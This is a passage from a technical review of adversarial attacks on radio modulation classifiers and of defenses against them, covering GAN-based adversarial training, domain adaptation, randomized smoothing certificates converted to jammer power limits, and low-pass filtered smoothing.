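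HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For a batch of m signals, table K lists the similarity of each pair of signals at the input, and table M lists the similarity of each pair inside the layer. HSIC is trace(KCMC)/(m − 1)², where the matrix C centers both tables by subtracting row and column averages. It is large if pairs that are similar in one table are also similar in the other, and close to zero if the tables are unrelated. Reducing the layers' dependence on the input should make them react less to small changes in it. Wang and colleagues supported this with a proof and experiments.

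The disentangled information bottleneck adversarial defense (DIBAD, 2024) applies the same measure, HSIC, to modulation classifiers. As Liu and colleagues describe it, DIBAD separates features that identify the modulation from redundant ones that carry the perturbation, which keeps the perturbation from affecting the decision. They warn that the separation may be incomplete under strong attacks, but they did not include DIBAD in their experiments. A perturbation that moves 16-QAM symbols toward 64-QAM points changes the features that identify the modulation, so no separation can remove the perturbation without removing those features too. An adaptive test would attack those features directly and report clean accuracy alongside the result.

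### Training on perturbations that have crossed a channel

A distant jammer rarely knows the exact channel to the receiver but may know its statistics. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, Sinha and Soysal (2023) train a classifier against such a jammer. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator turns random numbers into a perturbation δ within a power limit, without using the transmitted signal. They multiply δ by a randomly drawn channel H, which includes fading, shadowing by obstacles and loss over distance, to get the perturbation Hδ that arrives at the receiver.

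The generator is trained to raise the modulation classifier's loss. One discriminator also pushes Hδ to resemble Gaussian noise, so that the attack is hard to detect, and another pushes Hδ to resemble the FGM perturbation that an attacker would choose if there were no channel. Against an undefended VT-CNN2, the attack needed about 3 dB less perturbation power than earlier methods designed for an uncertain channel. For the defense, Sinha and Soysal add the generator's perturbations to the training signals and retrain the classifier on both the perturbed and original signals.

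In their tests on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, classifiers trained on FGM perturbations, or on those from a simpler generator that ignores the channel, gained little against the GAN attack. Training on the GAN's perturbations clearly improved accuracy against all three kinds of perturbation. This is the best direct support for the objection, since the failed defenses were not trained on perturbations distorted by a channel. But FGM takes only one step, and one-step training was a poor defense in Zhao and colleagues' experiment even without a channel, so a PGD-trained classifier would have been a fairer comparison.

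The attacker's generator had a different architecture from the defender's but was trained toward the same goals, so the GAN-trained classifier faced a kind of attack it had already seen in training. The attack was not adaptive in the sense of being newly designed to get around the defense. Sinha and Soysal say that the retrained classifier still recognizes unattacked signals well, but they give no percentage for any loss of accuracy.

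### When the receiver's own channel changes

The classifier also faces new conditions when it moves, or when its surroundings do. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, published in November 2025 by the same group as the meta-learning study, adds domain adaptation for this. The receiver keeps its original training data and collects signals from the new environment, nearly all of them unlabeled. The network splits into a feature extractor and a label predictor. A third component, the domain classifier, learns to tell from the extracted features whether a signal came from the old environment or the new one. The feature extractor trains to defeat it:

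min over extractor and predictor, max over domain classifier: L_old + L_new − L_domain

L_old and L_new are the ordinary classification losses on labeled signals from each environment. The extractor benefits when L_domain is large, which means that the domain classifier can't tell the environments apart. (This contest is also called "adversarial", but it takes place inside the receiver and involves no attacker.)

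*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* describes training on RML2016.10a and testing on RML2018.01A, using seven modulation schemes that both contain. Signal length, SNR range and channel simulation all changed with the dataset, so the results don't show how well the method handles any one of these changes alone, such as stronger fading. The perturbations came from substitute networks trained on RML2018.01A. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, converted from the paper's error rates, with 5 or 10 labeled signals per scheme from RML2018.01A.

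| Training on the old dataset | No adaptation | Fine-tuning, 5 | Domain adaptation, 5 | Fine-tuning, 10 | Domain adaptation, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 22.9 |
| Clean signals | 20.4 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 36.2 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial | 34.0 | 36.5 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Meta-learning | 46.4 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training carries over to the new dataset to some extent, since it beats clean training in every column. Meta-learning contributes most. Without any adaptation, it scores 12.4 points higher than ordinary adversarial training. When meta-learning is combined with domain adaptation, it scores 4 to 6 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. Random guessing among the seven schemes gives 14.3 percent accuracy.

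The table has no results without an attack. A network trained on clean signals might score poorly on RML2018.01A anyway, so the table does not show how much of the error comes from the perturbation and how much from the new signals. The held-out attacks again came from five of 55 combinations, which leaves every method represented in training. Domain adaptation makes the features from the two environments look alike overall, which is reasonable if both contain the same mix of schemes, as these balanced datasets do. If nearly all the new signals were QPSK, it could push some of them toward the features of other schemes, a further weakness that this experiment could hardly reveal.

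Li and colleagues tested adversarial training on a changed channel, using real transmissions. They recorded more than 30 million samples in 21 modulation schemes at around 2.4 GHz, indoors and outdoors, and trained their transformer on PGD perturbations scaled to the energy of the recorded background noise. Under PGD, the transformer scored about 5 points higher with this training than with the fixed-strength training of *SafeAMC*. They then calculated one perturbation for each modulation on the trained network itself and transmitted these perturbations from a second radio while the receiver picked up new signals.

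| Location | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Trained, attacked on recordings | Trained, attacked over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 92.57 | 5.31 | 67.51 | 20.97 |
| Indoors, clear path | 81.67 | 6.94 | 71.20 | 49.37 |
| Indoors, blocked path | 83.59 | 6.13 | 67.87 | 50.59 |

This attacker knew the defended network, which makes the test much harder than the transferred attacks in the meta-learning studies. But the channel may explain more of the drop between the last two columns than the perturbation does. In separate tests without an attacker, the same transformer design recognized only 64.93 percent of signals at a distance and power it hadn't trained on, and 55 to 58 percent on average at new locations. If the adversarially trained network generalizes about as well, an accuracy of 50 percent indoors means that the attack did little. The outdoor result is too low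 for poor generalization of this kind to be the only cause, and Li and colleagues attribute it to changes in wind, temperature, humidity and nearby objects. Their over-the-air results don't include a run with the attacker's radio switched off, which would separate the effect of the channel from that of the attack and show how much the training reduces accuracy on clean signals.

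## How does randomized smoothing guarantee a decision, and against how much power?

An adversarially trained classifier can still fail against a new attack or on a new channel, even if it has withstood earlier attacks. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack method. The receiver makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, no perturbation below a calculated power can change the outcome. But protecting against a strong attacker takes a lot of noise, which also makes modulation schemes hard to tell apart.

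### The smoothing theorem

Let f be an ordinary modulation classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise that shifts each I and Q value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives whichever answer f would give most often:

g(x) = the scheme c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Call the winner's probability p_A and the runner-up's p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with an l2 norm below

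R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The certified radius R grows with the noise and with the winner's lead. Earlier proofs for the same kind of vote gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof can certify a radius larger than R without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, the vote would change for some base classifier with the same vote probabilities.

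The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be VT-CNN2, a ResNet or any other network. It also holds however an attacker distributes the perturbation's energy, even if all of it goes into one I/Q sample.

Practitioners usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, which simplifies the radius to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This shortcut gives the same radius as the full formula if only two schemes get votes. But if the votes split 60, 20 and 20 percent among three schemes, the full formula gives 0.55σ and the shortcut only 0.25σ. If no scheme gets more than half of the votes, the shortcut certifies nothing. Modulation classifiers often confuse several similar schemes, so the smaller radius could matter more for them than for a classifier with two likely answers.

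### Why no smaller perturbation can change the vote

Suppose there are two schemes, A and B, and f classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies of x as A. The copies form a cloud around x, and a perturbation δ moves its center to x + δ. The vote changes if f classifies less than half of the moved cloud as A. The defender knows only the 90 percent figure, so the guarantee must hold for the least favorable f consistent with it.

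The worst f answers B at the points that the move makes relatively more likely. Answering B there takes few votes from A before the attack and many after it. This is the reasoning of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a point depends only on the point's position along δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the problem reduces to one dimension.

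The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which is 1.28σ in this example. After the perturbation moves the center toward the boundary, A's share of the votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A perturbation of length σ can reduce A's share to Φ(0.28), or 61 percent. The share can fall to one half at a length of 1.28σ, which is the certified radius. With more than two schemes, the runner-up's share can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and setting this equal to A's reduced share gives the full formula for the radius.

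A real network's decision boundary is rarely flat and perpendicular to the attacker's direction, so a smoothed classifier usually withstands perturbations somewhat larger than the certified radius R. For a linear two-class classifier, though, R is exact, and a perturbation just beyond it can change the predicted class.

### Sampling, voting and abstaining

For a deep network, p_A can only be estimated. The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

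1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify a new and much larger batch of n copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A from that count. The true value may lie below the bound with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

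The separate batches matter because reusing the votes that selected a scheme to estimate p_A would tend to overestimate it if the scheme won partly by luck. The noise also has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could fit a perturbation to them, and the statistical bound would no longer apply.

If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.89 and the radius is 1.23σ, slightly less than the 1.28σ that an exact p_A of 0.9 would give. Even a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius, because n identical votes show only that p_A ≥ α^(1/n). With 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, that bound is 0.99931 and R is at most 3.20σ. With 100,000 votes, R is at most 3.81σ.

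A receiver that needs an answer but no radius can use fewer votes. It takes the two schemes with the most votes and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split those votes at least as unevenly. If the probability is above α, it abstains. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, Cohen and colleagues found that this test abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 votes, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

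The base classifier must also work on noisy inputs, so its training set should contain noise of the same strength. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct answer and a radius of at least a given size, depends on σ. For a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier in the study had a certified accuracy of 49 percent and a clean accuracy of 67 percent. For a radius of 3, the best classifier needed noise with four times the amplitude, and the figures fell to 12 and 44 percent. Radio classifiers have some advantage here because their training data already include very noisy signals.

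### From a radius to a power

Radio engineers need the radius as a power ratio. Let x have d real values, two for each I/Q sample. Its energy is ‖x‖² and the expected energy of the added noise is dσ², so the SNR that the smoothing noise alone would produce is

smoothing SNR = ‖x‖² / (dσ²)

Write the radius as R = cσ, where c depends on the vote. A perturbation at the edge of the guarantee has energy c²σ², which gives

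certified SPR = ‖x‖² / (c²σ²) = d · (smoothing SNR) / c²

The certified SPR (signal-to-perturbation ratio) bounds the attacker's power, and a lower value means protection against a stronger attack. In decibels, it exceeds the smoothing SNR by 10 log₁₀(d/c²). For 128 I/Q samples, d is 256. With 10,000 unanimous votes, c is 3.20 and the difference is 14.0 dB. Certifying an SPR of 20 dB, where the perturbation has 1 percent of the signal's power, therefore requires smoothing noise at an SNR of 6 dB or lower. That noise has at least 25 times the perturbation's power.

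If the lower bound on p_A is 0.9, c is 1.28 and the difference grows to 21.9 dB. The smoothing noise must then be stronger than the signal, at an SNR of −1.9 dB. The longer signals in RML2018.01A have 1,024 I/Q samples, so d = 2,048 and the smoothing SNR must be 9 dB lower in each case. A 20 dB certificate then requires a smoothing SNR of −3.0 dB with 10,000 unanimous votes and −11.0 dB with a lower bound of 0.9.

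The table gives the highest smoothing SNR that can certify an SPR of 20 dB when every vote goes to the same scheme, with α = 0.001.

| Unanimous votes | Radius | 128 I/Q samples | 1,024 I/Q samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55σ | −9.3 dB | −18.3 dB |
| 100 | 1.50σ | −0.6 dB | −9.6 dB |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 3.7 dB | −5.3 dB |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 6.0 dB | −3.0 dB |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 7.5 dB | −1.5 dB |

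These are best cases, since a classifier must be almost perfect at 6 dB to get all 10,000 noisy copies right at that SNR. The receiver's own noise doesn't help, because the receiver gets only one draw of it and cannot take a vote over others. That noise also makes classification harder. A signal received at 10 dB has a total SNR of about 4 dB after smoothing noise is added at 6 dB.

For 16-QAM and 64-QAM, the requirement looks out of reach. RML2016.10a has about eight samples per symbol, so a good receiver filter could remove most of the smoothing noise and raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 6 dB to roughly 15 dB. Most methods in the comparison by Urriza and colleagues needed about 17 dB, even with 50 symbols. Since the two schemes merge at 19.2 dB, no defense could certify both against attacks much stronger than 20 dB. A smoothed classifier has much more margin with BPSK and QPSK. *Filtered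 Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is relevant here because it combines the vote with a low-pass filter.

At the same power, a longer signal has more energy, so the same certified radius allows a perturbation with a smaller fraction of the signal's energy. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, where they certified one-second keyword recordings and five-second environmental sounds with 10,000 votes and the same noise. Both sets had a median radius of 3.2σ, the maximum, but the certified power ratios were 83.98 dB for the short recordings and 90.97 dB for the long ones. The 7 dB difference corresponds to the fivefold difference in length.

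However, longer signals also give the classifier more evidence. If eight times as many samples allowed it to tolerate eight times as much noise power, the certified SPR wouldn't change. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument about high-resolution images. A modulation classifier's noise tolerance probably grows more slowly than the number of samples, because the classifier doesn't know the transmitted symbols, and at low SNR the evidence each symbol provides for one scheme over another falls faster than the SNR.

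### What exactly has the guarantee?

The theorem protects the vector to which the receiver adds noise, which isn't always the signal at the antenna. In the audio study, Park and colleagues also added noise to a spectrogram-like representation of the sound. This raised certified accuracy on the environmental sounds from 65.53 to 68.42 percent, but the certificate then bounded changes to that representation, not the sound's power. The same problem would arise for modulation classifiers that use spectrograms or constellation images, because a radius in pixels doesn't translate directly into a limit on a jammer's transmit power.

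Received signals differ greatly in power, which is why Maroto and colleagues argue for measuring attacks by SPR instead of an absolute norm. For the same reason, a fixed σ gives weak and strong signals different certified SPRs. The theorem requires a σ that doesn't change with the input, so the receiver can't choose σ separately for each signal. It can instead scale every signal to the same power and then add noise with a fixed σ. A perturbation also affects the scaling, but only slightly. At an SPR of 20 dB, it can move the scaled signal by at most 0.1001 of its norm, compared with 0.1 without scaling.

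Any processing applied after the noise is added is part of the certified classifier. If the receiver clips large values at that stage, the guarantee applies to the clipper and network together, not to the network alone. In one test by Park and colleagues, clipping changed the waveform about 270 times as much as the noise did, because it cut off much of the signal itself. Certified accuracy on the keyword recordings fell from 92.25 to 80.05 percent. Rescaling to the original average power after adding noise changed almost nothing.

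### How strongly may the attacker transmit?

The certified bound limits the perturbation that arrives. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the attacker's channel multiplies each transmitted sample by a gain h. If the gain is the same throughout the window, the guarantee covers every transmitted perturbation with energy

‖δ_transmitted‖² < R² / |h|²

If the gain varies from sample to sample, |h| has to be the largest value, since the attacker could concentrate the energy there.

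It is often easier to compare two transmitters. Let G_s and G_a be the power gains from the legitimate transmitter and from the attacker to the receiver. The attacker's power has to stay below

P_a < P_s · (G_s / G_a) / (certified SPR)

Suppose the legitimate transmitter uses 1 watt and the certified SPR is 20 dB. If the attacker and the transmitter are equally far from the receiver, the guarantee covers attackers transmitting at up to 10 milliwatts. In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so this limit rises to 1 watt for an attacker ten times farther away and drops to 0.1 milliwatts for one ten times closer. Under Rayleigh fading, a common model for channels with many reflections, the attacker's received power exceeds its average by at least 6.6 dB about 1 percent of the time. Keeping the perturbation within the bound the other 99 percent of the time lowers the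 limit for the equally distant attacker from 10 to 2.2 milliwatts.

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal needs no such conversion, because the signal and the perturbation share one channel and their power ratio stays about the same on the way to an eavesdropper. To stay outside the guarantee, this attacker only needs to put more than the certified fraction of its own power into the perturbation.

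### Smoothing a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to modulation classification, using the VT-CNN2 classifier and the RML2016.10a dataset. Their experiments have two parts, and only the second involves a vote.

In the first part, Kim and colleagues added k noisy copies of every training signal to the training set and then used the network normally. With k = 10 and an SNR of 10 dB, training noise of σ = 0.001 or 0.005 made the classifier more accurate than the original at every attack strength. The weaker noise helped more against weak perturbations, and the stronger noise helped more against strong ones. At σ = 0.01, the classifier was less accurate than the original under weak attacks but more accurate under strong ones. Adding more copies also improved robustness but made training take longer. According to Kim and colleagues, extra examples help, even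 if they are noisy copies, because the dataset has fewer training signals than the network has weights.

This defense is useful and takes little compute, but without a vote it has no certificate. Its results are accuracies against particular attacks, like those for adversarial training. Sinha and Soysal later tested the same kind of training against their channel-aware attack. With σ = 0.005 and 10 or 30 copies, accuracy improved at every PNR they tried. They object that finding the best σ and k requires knowing the momentary channel between the attacker and the receiver. This is a fair criticism of tuning against one jammer, but a certificate doesn't require that knowledge, because the defender chooses σ and the guarantee covers any perturbation that arrives with less than the certified power.

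Kim and colleagues trained with σ = 0.001 and k = 20, then took a vote over 20 noisy copies of each perturbed test signal. One attacked 64-QAM signal got 14 votes for 64-QAM and 6 for 16-QAM. Twenty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly with probability 0.115, which is above the limit of 0.05, so the classifier abstained even though the majority was right. A vote of 15 to 5 would have been enough. An attacker had perturbed another 64-QAM signal to look like 8PSK, but the classifier labeled all 20 noisy copies 64-QAM. The perturbation had apparently moved the signal into a small region that the classifier gets wrong, and a little noise was enough to move it out again.

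Kim and colleagues describe the unanimous result as certified with 95 percent confidence. Their test shows only that, with that confidence, the smoothed classifier would label this received signal 64-QAM after infinitely many votes. It gives no radius. Concluding that the signal would have received the same label before the attack also requires knowing that the perturbation was smaller than R.

Twenty unanimous votes support a small radius. At 95 percent confidence, p_A is at least 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861, which gives R = 1.08σ, or 0.00108 for σ = 0.001. A 15 to 5 vote supports a radius of only 0.11σ at the same confidence. At 99.9 percent confidence (α = 0.001), the radius for a unanimous vote would be half as large. Strictly, the candidate class should come from a separate batch of votes.

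The dataset's scale allows a rough conversion to power. RML2016.10a divides each signal by the sum of its 128 magnitudes, so its l2 norm is at least 0.088. If the experiment kept that scale, the unanimous vote certifies an SPR of 38 dB at best. For a signal at 10 dB SNR, the perturbation would be about 28 dB below the receiver's noise, too weak to do much harm to most classifiers even without a defense. Ten thousand unanimous votes would improve the bound to about 29 dB at the same σ, and to about 15 dB at σ = 0.005. But the smoothing noise at σ = 0.005 is nearly as powerful as the signal, so 10,000 correct answers in a row would be very hard to get.

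Two more recent experiments on related signals suggest that noise and voting do not easily defend a receiver in practice. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) tested the method on synthetic-aperture radar images, which a moving radar assembles from its echoes. The table shows the paper's accuracy results in percent.

| Attack | No defense | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
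|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 28.91 | 20.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 24.06 | 20.36 |
| PGD, ε = 0.002 | 7.07 | 11.45 | 20.36 | 20.91 |

The weakest noise preserved clean accuracy but barely helped against the stronger attack, while more noise made the classifier nearly useless. The sharp drop in accuracy could also mean that the base classifier was trained with too little noise, in which case retraining it with more might recover some of the accuracy.

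In radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters, *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) compared a Gaussian-smoothed model with its own defense under PGD. The smoothed model was slightly more accurate without an attack, but it fell behind once the perturbation was stronger than an SPR of 21 dB, and fell further behind as the perturbation grew. The comparison measured empirical accuracy, not certified radii.

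### What the guarantee leaves out

Most obviously, the theorem does not cover perturbations above the certified radius. The smoothed classifier may withstand them, but this is not guaranteed, and a jammer with a powerful enough amplifier can exceed the radius.

The guarantee also covers additive changes only. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes the scope of smoothing in the same way. The guarantee still holds when a perturbation passes through the attacker's own channel, because the perturbation is still added to the signal at the receiver. Changes to the signal's channel, however, multiply the signal itself. Rotating every I/Q sample by an angle θ moves the signal by 2 sin(θ/2) times its norm. A 20 dB certificate therefore covers a rotation of at most 5.7 degrees or an amplitude change of at most 10 percent, and a 30 dB certificate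 covers a rotation of only 1.8 degrees. A small mismatch between oscillators can rotate a constellation by more than that, so a certified answer may change when the same transmission arrives over another channel.

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that always answers "QPSK" has an infinite radius because no perturbation changes its answer, and a smoothed network that consistently mistakes a 64-QAM signal for 16-QAM can certify the wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes such cases in a laboratory, where the tester knows the true labels, but a receiver in the field doesn't have them. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of models that decode signals from the nervous system, likewise found that a model can pass certification and still fail at its task, and recommends reporting adversarial and statistical tests alongside the certificate.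 A certificate can also be wrong by chance. With α = 0.001, a receiver that certifies a thousand signals may issue about one false certificate.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker within the radius can still force the receiver to abstain. If p_A is 0.9 and the perturbation is 90 percent as long as the certified radius, the correct scheme's share of the votes falls to 55 percent in the worst case. That is still a majority, as guaranteed, but with 100 votes and α = 0.001 the receiver needs at least 67 to answer, so it would abstain about 99 percent of the time. Ten thousand votes would almost always be enough. For a cognitive radio that is not allowed to transmit until it has identified a signal, repeated abstention could be as damaging as a wrong answer.

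### The cost of thousands of votes

Each vote requires one pass through the network. With 100,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one small image on a graphics card of the time, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At the small-image speed, 10,000 votes take 1.5 seconds. In that time, a receiver that records a million I/Q samples per second collects more than 11,000 new windows of 128 samples. VT-CNN2 is a much smaller network and current hardware is faster, but even with a hundredfold speedup, the receiver could not certify every window. Certificates are more practical for evaluating a classifier before deployment, and the deployed receiver can then classify signals with fewer votes.

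Using fewer votes for every signal saves time, but it shrinks the certified radius of some signals much more than others. A signal with p_A near 0.9 gets almost its full radius from 10,000 votes, while one that is almost never misclassified needs far more. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) therefore adjusts the number of votes to each input, and criticizes uniform cuts for reducing radii unpredictably. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation but have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs and not for each one. Such guarantees may suit a spectrum monitor better than a military receiver whose opponent chooses which signals to attack.

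*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks designed to limit how much they can amplify a change in the input. These networks can certify an answer in a single pass, without voting. If any perturbation δ changes a network's scores by at most K‖δ‖ in l2 norm, and the winning score leads by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 · K) can change the answer. This guarantee is deterministic, but it requires a network built or trained to have a small K. For an ordinary network, multiplying the limits of the individual layers usually gives a very loose bound on K.

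*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to a neural radio receiver that reconstructs images. Le and colleagues bound how far the receiver's output can move when its input varies within a stated range, by computing bounds layer by layer. Their certificate also covers the phase rotation left by imperfect channel estimation. A standard calculation lets each received symbol vary separately, which includes many combinations that no single rotation could produce. They instead model the rotation as an extra linear layer before the network, so only the two components of one complex gain vary.

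Training for a smaller K lowered the largest decoder's bound on amplification from 215.6 to 25.5. For phase errors of up to 10 degrees, this training combined with the rotation layer certified 192 cases as safe, while the same training with the standard calculation certified 19. In transmissions between two inexpensive radios, the worst reconstruction error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. This result is consistent with the certificate, but a transmission test cannot prove that the limit always holds.

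Earlier work certified networks for antenna selection, power control and traffic prediction. The rotation layer should work for modulation classifiers too, because their output is simpler than an image decoder's and a phase offset acts on I/Q samples in the same way. It would be harder to train a classifier with a small K that can still separate dense constellations, whose points are close together.

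## Can filtering raise the power that smoothing guarantees?

Randomized smoothing adds noise across the whole sampled band, but most radio signals fill only part of it. A low-pass filter, which passes low frequencies and weakens high ones, can remove much of that noise before it reaches the classifier. The filter also weakens any perturbation outside the signal's band. In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues combine such a filter with smoothing, hoping to get a guarantee with less loss of accuracy.

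### Signals and perturbations in the spectrum

A Fourier transform splits a window of I/Q samples into waves of different frequencies. Windows in RML2016.10a have 128 samples, so frequency index k means k cycles per window, and the highest frequency is index 64. With eight samples per symbol, the symbol rate is index 16, and a digital signal needs little more than half the symbol rate on either side of zero. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues averaged the spectra of signals at an SNR of 18 dB. Nearly all the energy of the clean signals was below index 15, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread over a much wider range.

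Their filter is a Butterworth low-pass filter, a standard design with a flat response at low frequencies. It multiplies the power at index k by

|H(k)|² = 1 / (1 + (k/k_c)^(2m))

where k_c is the cut-off, the frequency at which half of the power gets through. The order m sets how steeply the response falls. A higher order also shifts the waveform more in time, so they chose m = 2.

The perturbations are less spread out than this description suggests. For each modulation scheme, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured how much power the signal and its perturbation lost in a filter with a cut-off of 5. The last column is the difference between the two losses, which is the filter's effect on the SPR.

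| Scheme | Signal loss | Perturbation loss | Change in SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.75 dB | 3.83 dB | +2.08 dB |
| QPSK | 1.59 dB | 3.37 dB | +1.78 dB |
| 16-QAM | 1.62 dB | 2.52 dB | +0.90 dB |
| 64-QAM | 1.63 dB | 2.51 dB | +0.88 dB |
| PAM4 | 1.65 dB | 1.77 dB | +0.12 dB |
| AM-SSB | 9.79 dB | 2.99 dB | −6.80 dB |
| Average of all 11 | 1.94 dB | 2.47 dB | +0.53 dB |

By the formula above, a perturbation with equal power at every frequency would lose about 10.6 dB in this filter. The actual perturbations lost 2.47 dB on average, so more than half of their power was at the same low frequencies as the signal.

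Filtering clearly fails for AM-SSB, a form of AM that transmits only one of the two usual sidebands. The loss of 9.79 dB is close to what white noise would lose, which suggests that the dataset's AM-SSB examples have an almost flat spectrum. A filter can't separate such a signal from anything else. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suggest instead that a symmetric filter may not suit a one-sided signal, but a symmetric filter passes a sideband equally well on either side of zero frequency.

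Zhang, Zhong and colleagues chose the cut-off by measuring accuracy under attack. When they filtered only the test signals, accuracy first rose with the cut-off, because a very narrow filter removes what the classifier needs, and then fell as more of the perturbation got through. When they also trained the classifier on filtered signals, accuracy was higher and leveled off. They chose a cut-off of 20, which gave the best accuracy under all the attacks. This choice is odd because, in their own spectral measurements, a filter with a cut-off above 15 weakened the signal and the perturbation about equally. A cut-off of 20 should therefore hardly change the SPR, so any gain in accuracy must come mostly from something else.

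### Noise before the filter or after it

The guarantee depends on whether the receiver adds the noise before or after filtering. If it adds the noise first, the filter counts as part of the base classifier, and the formula for the certified radius R doesn't change. The filter can then help only by making the vote clearer, or by allowing more noise for an equally clear vote. With a cut-off of 20, it removes about two thirds of the added noise power, a reduction of 4.6 dB. If the classifier were equally sensitive to noise at all frequencies, σ could rise by 4.6 dB without making classification harder, and the certified power would rise by the same amount. The real gain is probably smaller, since a convolutional network can learn to ignore empty frequencies without a filter.

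The benefit of filtering also depends on how many samples the receiver takes per symbol. At eight samples per symbol, most of the band is empty. At two, a typical digital signal fills about two thirds of the band, and even a perfect filter would remove less than 2 dB of noise.

If the filter comes first, the receiver adds noise to an already filtered signal, and the theorem applies to that signal. To translate the radius back to the input, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use the filter's Lipschitz constant K, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two signals. For a filter H and two inputs x and x′,

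‖Hx − Hx′‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

If two inputs are less than R/K apart, the filtered signals stay within the radius R of each other, so the certified radius at the input is R/K.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues add that a smaller Lipschitz constant can make the certified robustness larger, usually while lowering certified accuracy. For a linear filter, K is the largest gain at any frequency. The Butterworth filter above has a gain of 1 at zero frequency and less everywhere else, so K = 1 and the radius doesn't change. Halving the gain would double R/K, but it would also halve the signal's amplitude while the smoothing noise stayed the same. The classifier would face noise 6 dB stronger relative to the signal, just as it would if the defender had doubled σ instead.

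### Stronger interference outside the band

The radius R/K treats every perturbation as if the filter passed it at full strength. With the filter first, the vote depends on the perturbation δ only through its filtered version, so the actual condition is

‖Hδ‖ < R

Apart from edge effects at the ends of the window, a perturbation concentrated at index k can have 1/|H(k)|² times the power of one at zero frequency. The table applies this to a filter with a cut-off of 20 and a vote that certifies an SPR of 20 dB within the band.

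| Frequency index of the perturbation | Weakened by | Lowest certified SPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 dB | 19.7 dB |
| 20 | 3.0 dB | 17.0 dB |
| 30 | 7.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| 40 | 12.3 dB | 7.7 dB |
| 64 | 20.2 dB | −0.2 dB |

At the edge of the band, the guarantee covers interference as strong as the signal. This is useful against a transmitter on a neighboring channel, whether the interference is deliberate or accidental.

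*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) covers the limiting case of a filter that removes some directions completely. The method projects an image onto p chosen directions, the columns of a matrix U, and adds noise only in those directions. The vote then provably stays the same for every perturbation δ with ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R. The certified region is a ball in the p directions that the projection keeps, extended without limit in all the others. An ideal low-pass filter with a cut-off of 20 keeps 41 complex frequencies, or 82 of the 256 dimensions of a RadioML window. A perturbation confined to the other 174 dimensions cannot change the vote at any power.

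With an ideal filter P, this stronger guarantee holds whether the noise is added before or after filtering. Filtering twice is the same as filtering once, so P(x + δ + ε) = P(x + Pδ + ε) for every noise draw ε. Adding the noise first therefore certifies every δ with ‖Pδ‖ < R. It is also the better design because the filter then keeps out-of-band noise away from the classifier. The Butterworth filter passes some signal at every frequency, and with the noise first its guarantee remains ‖δ‖ < R.

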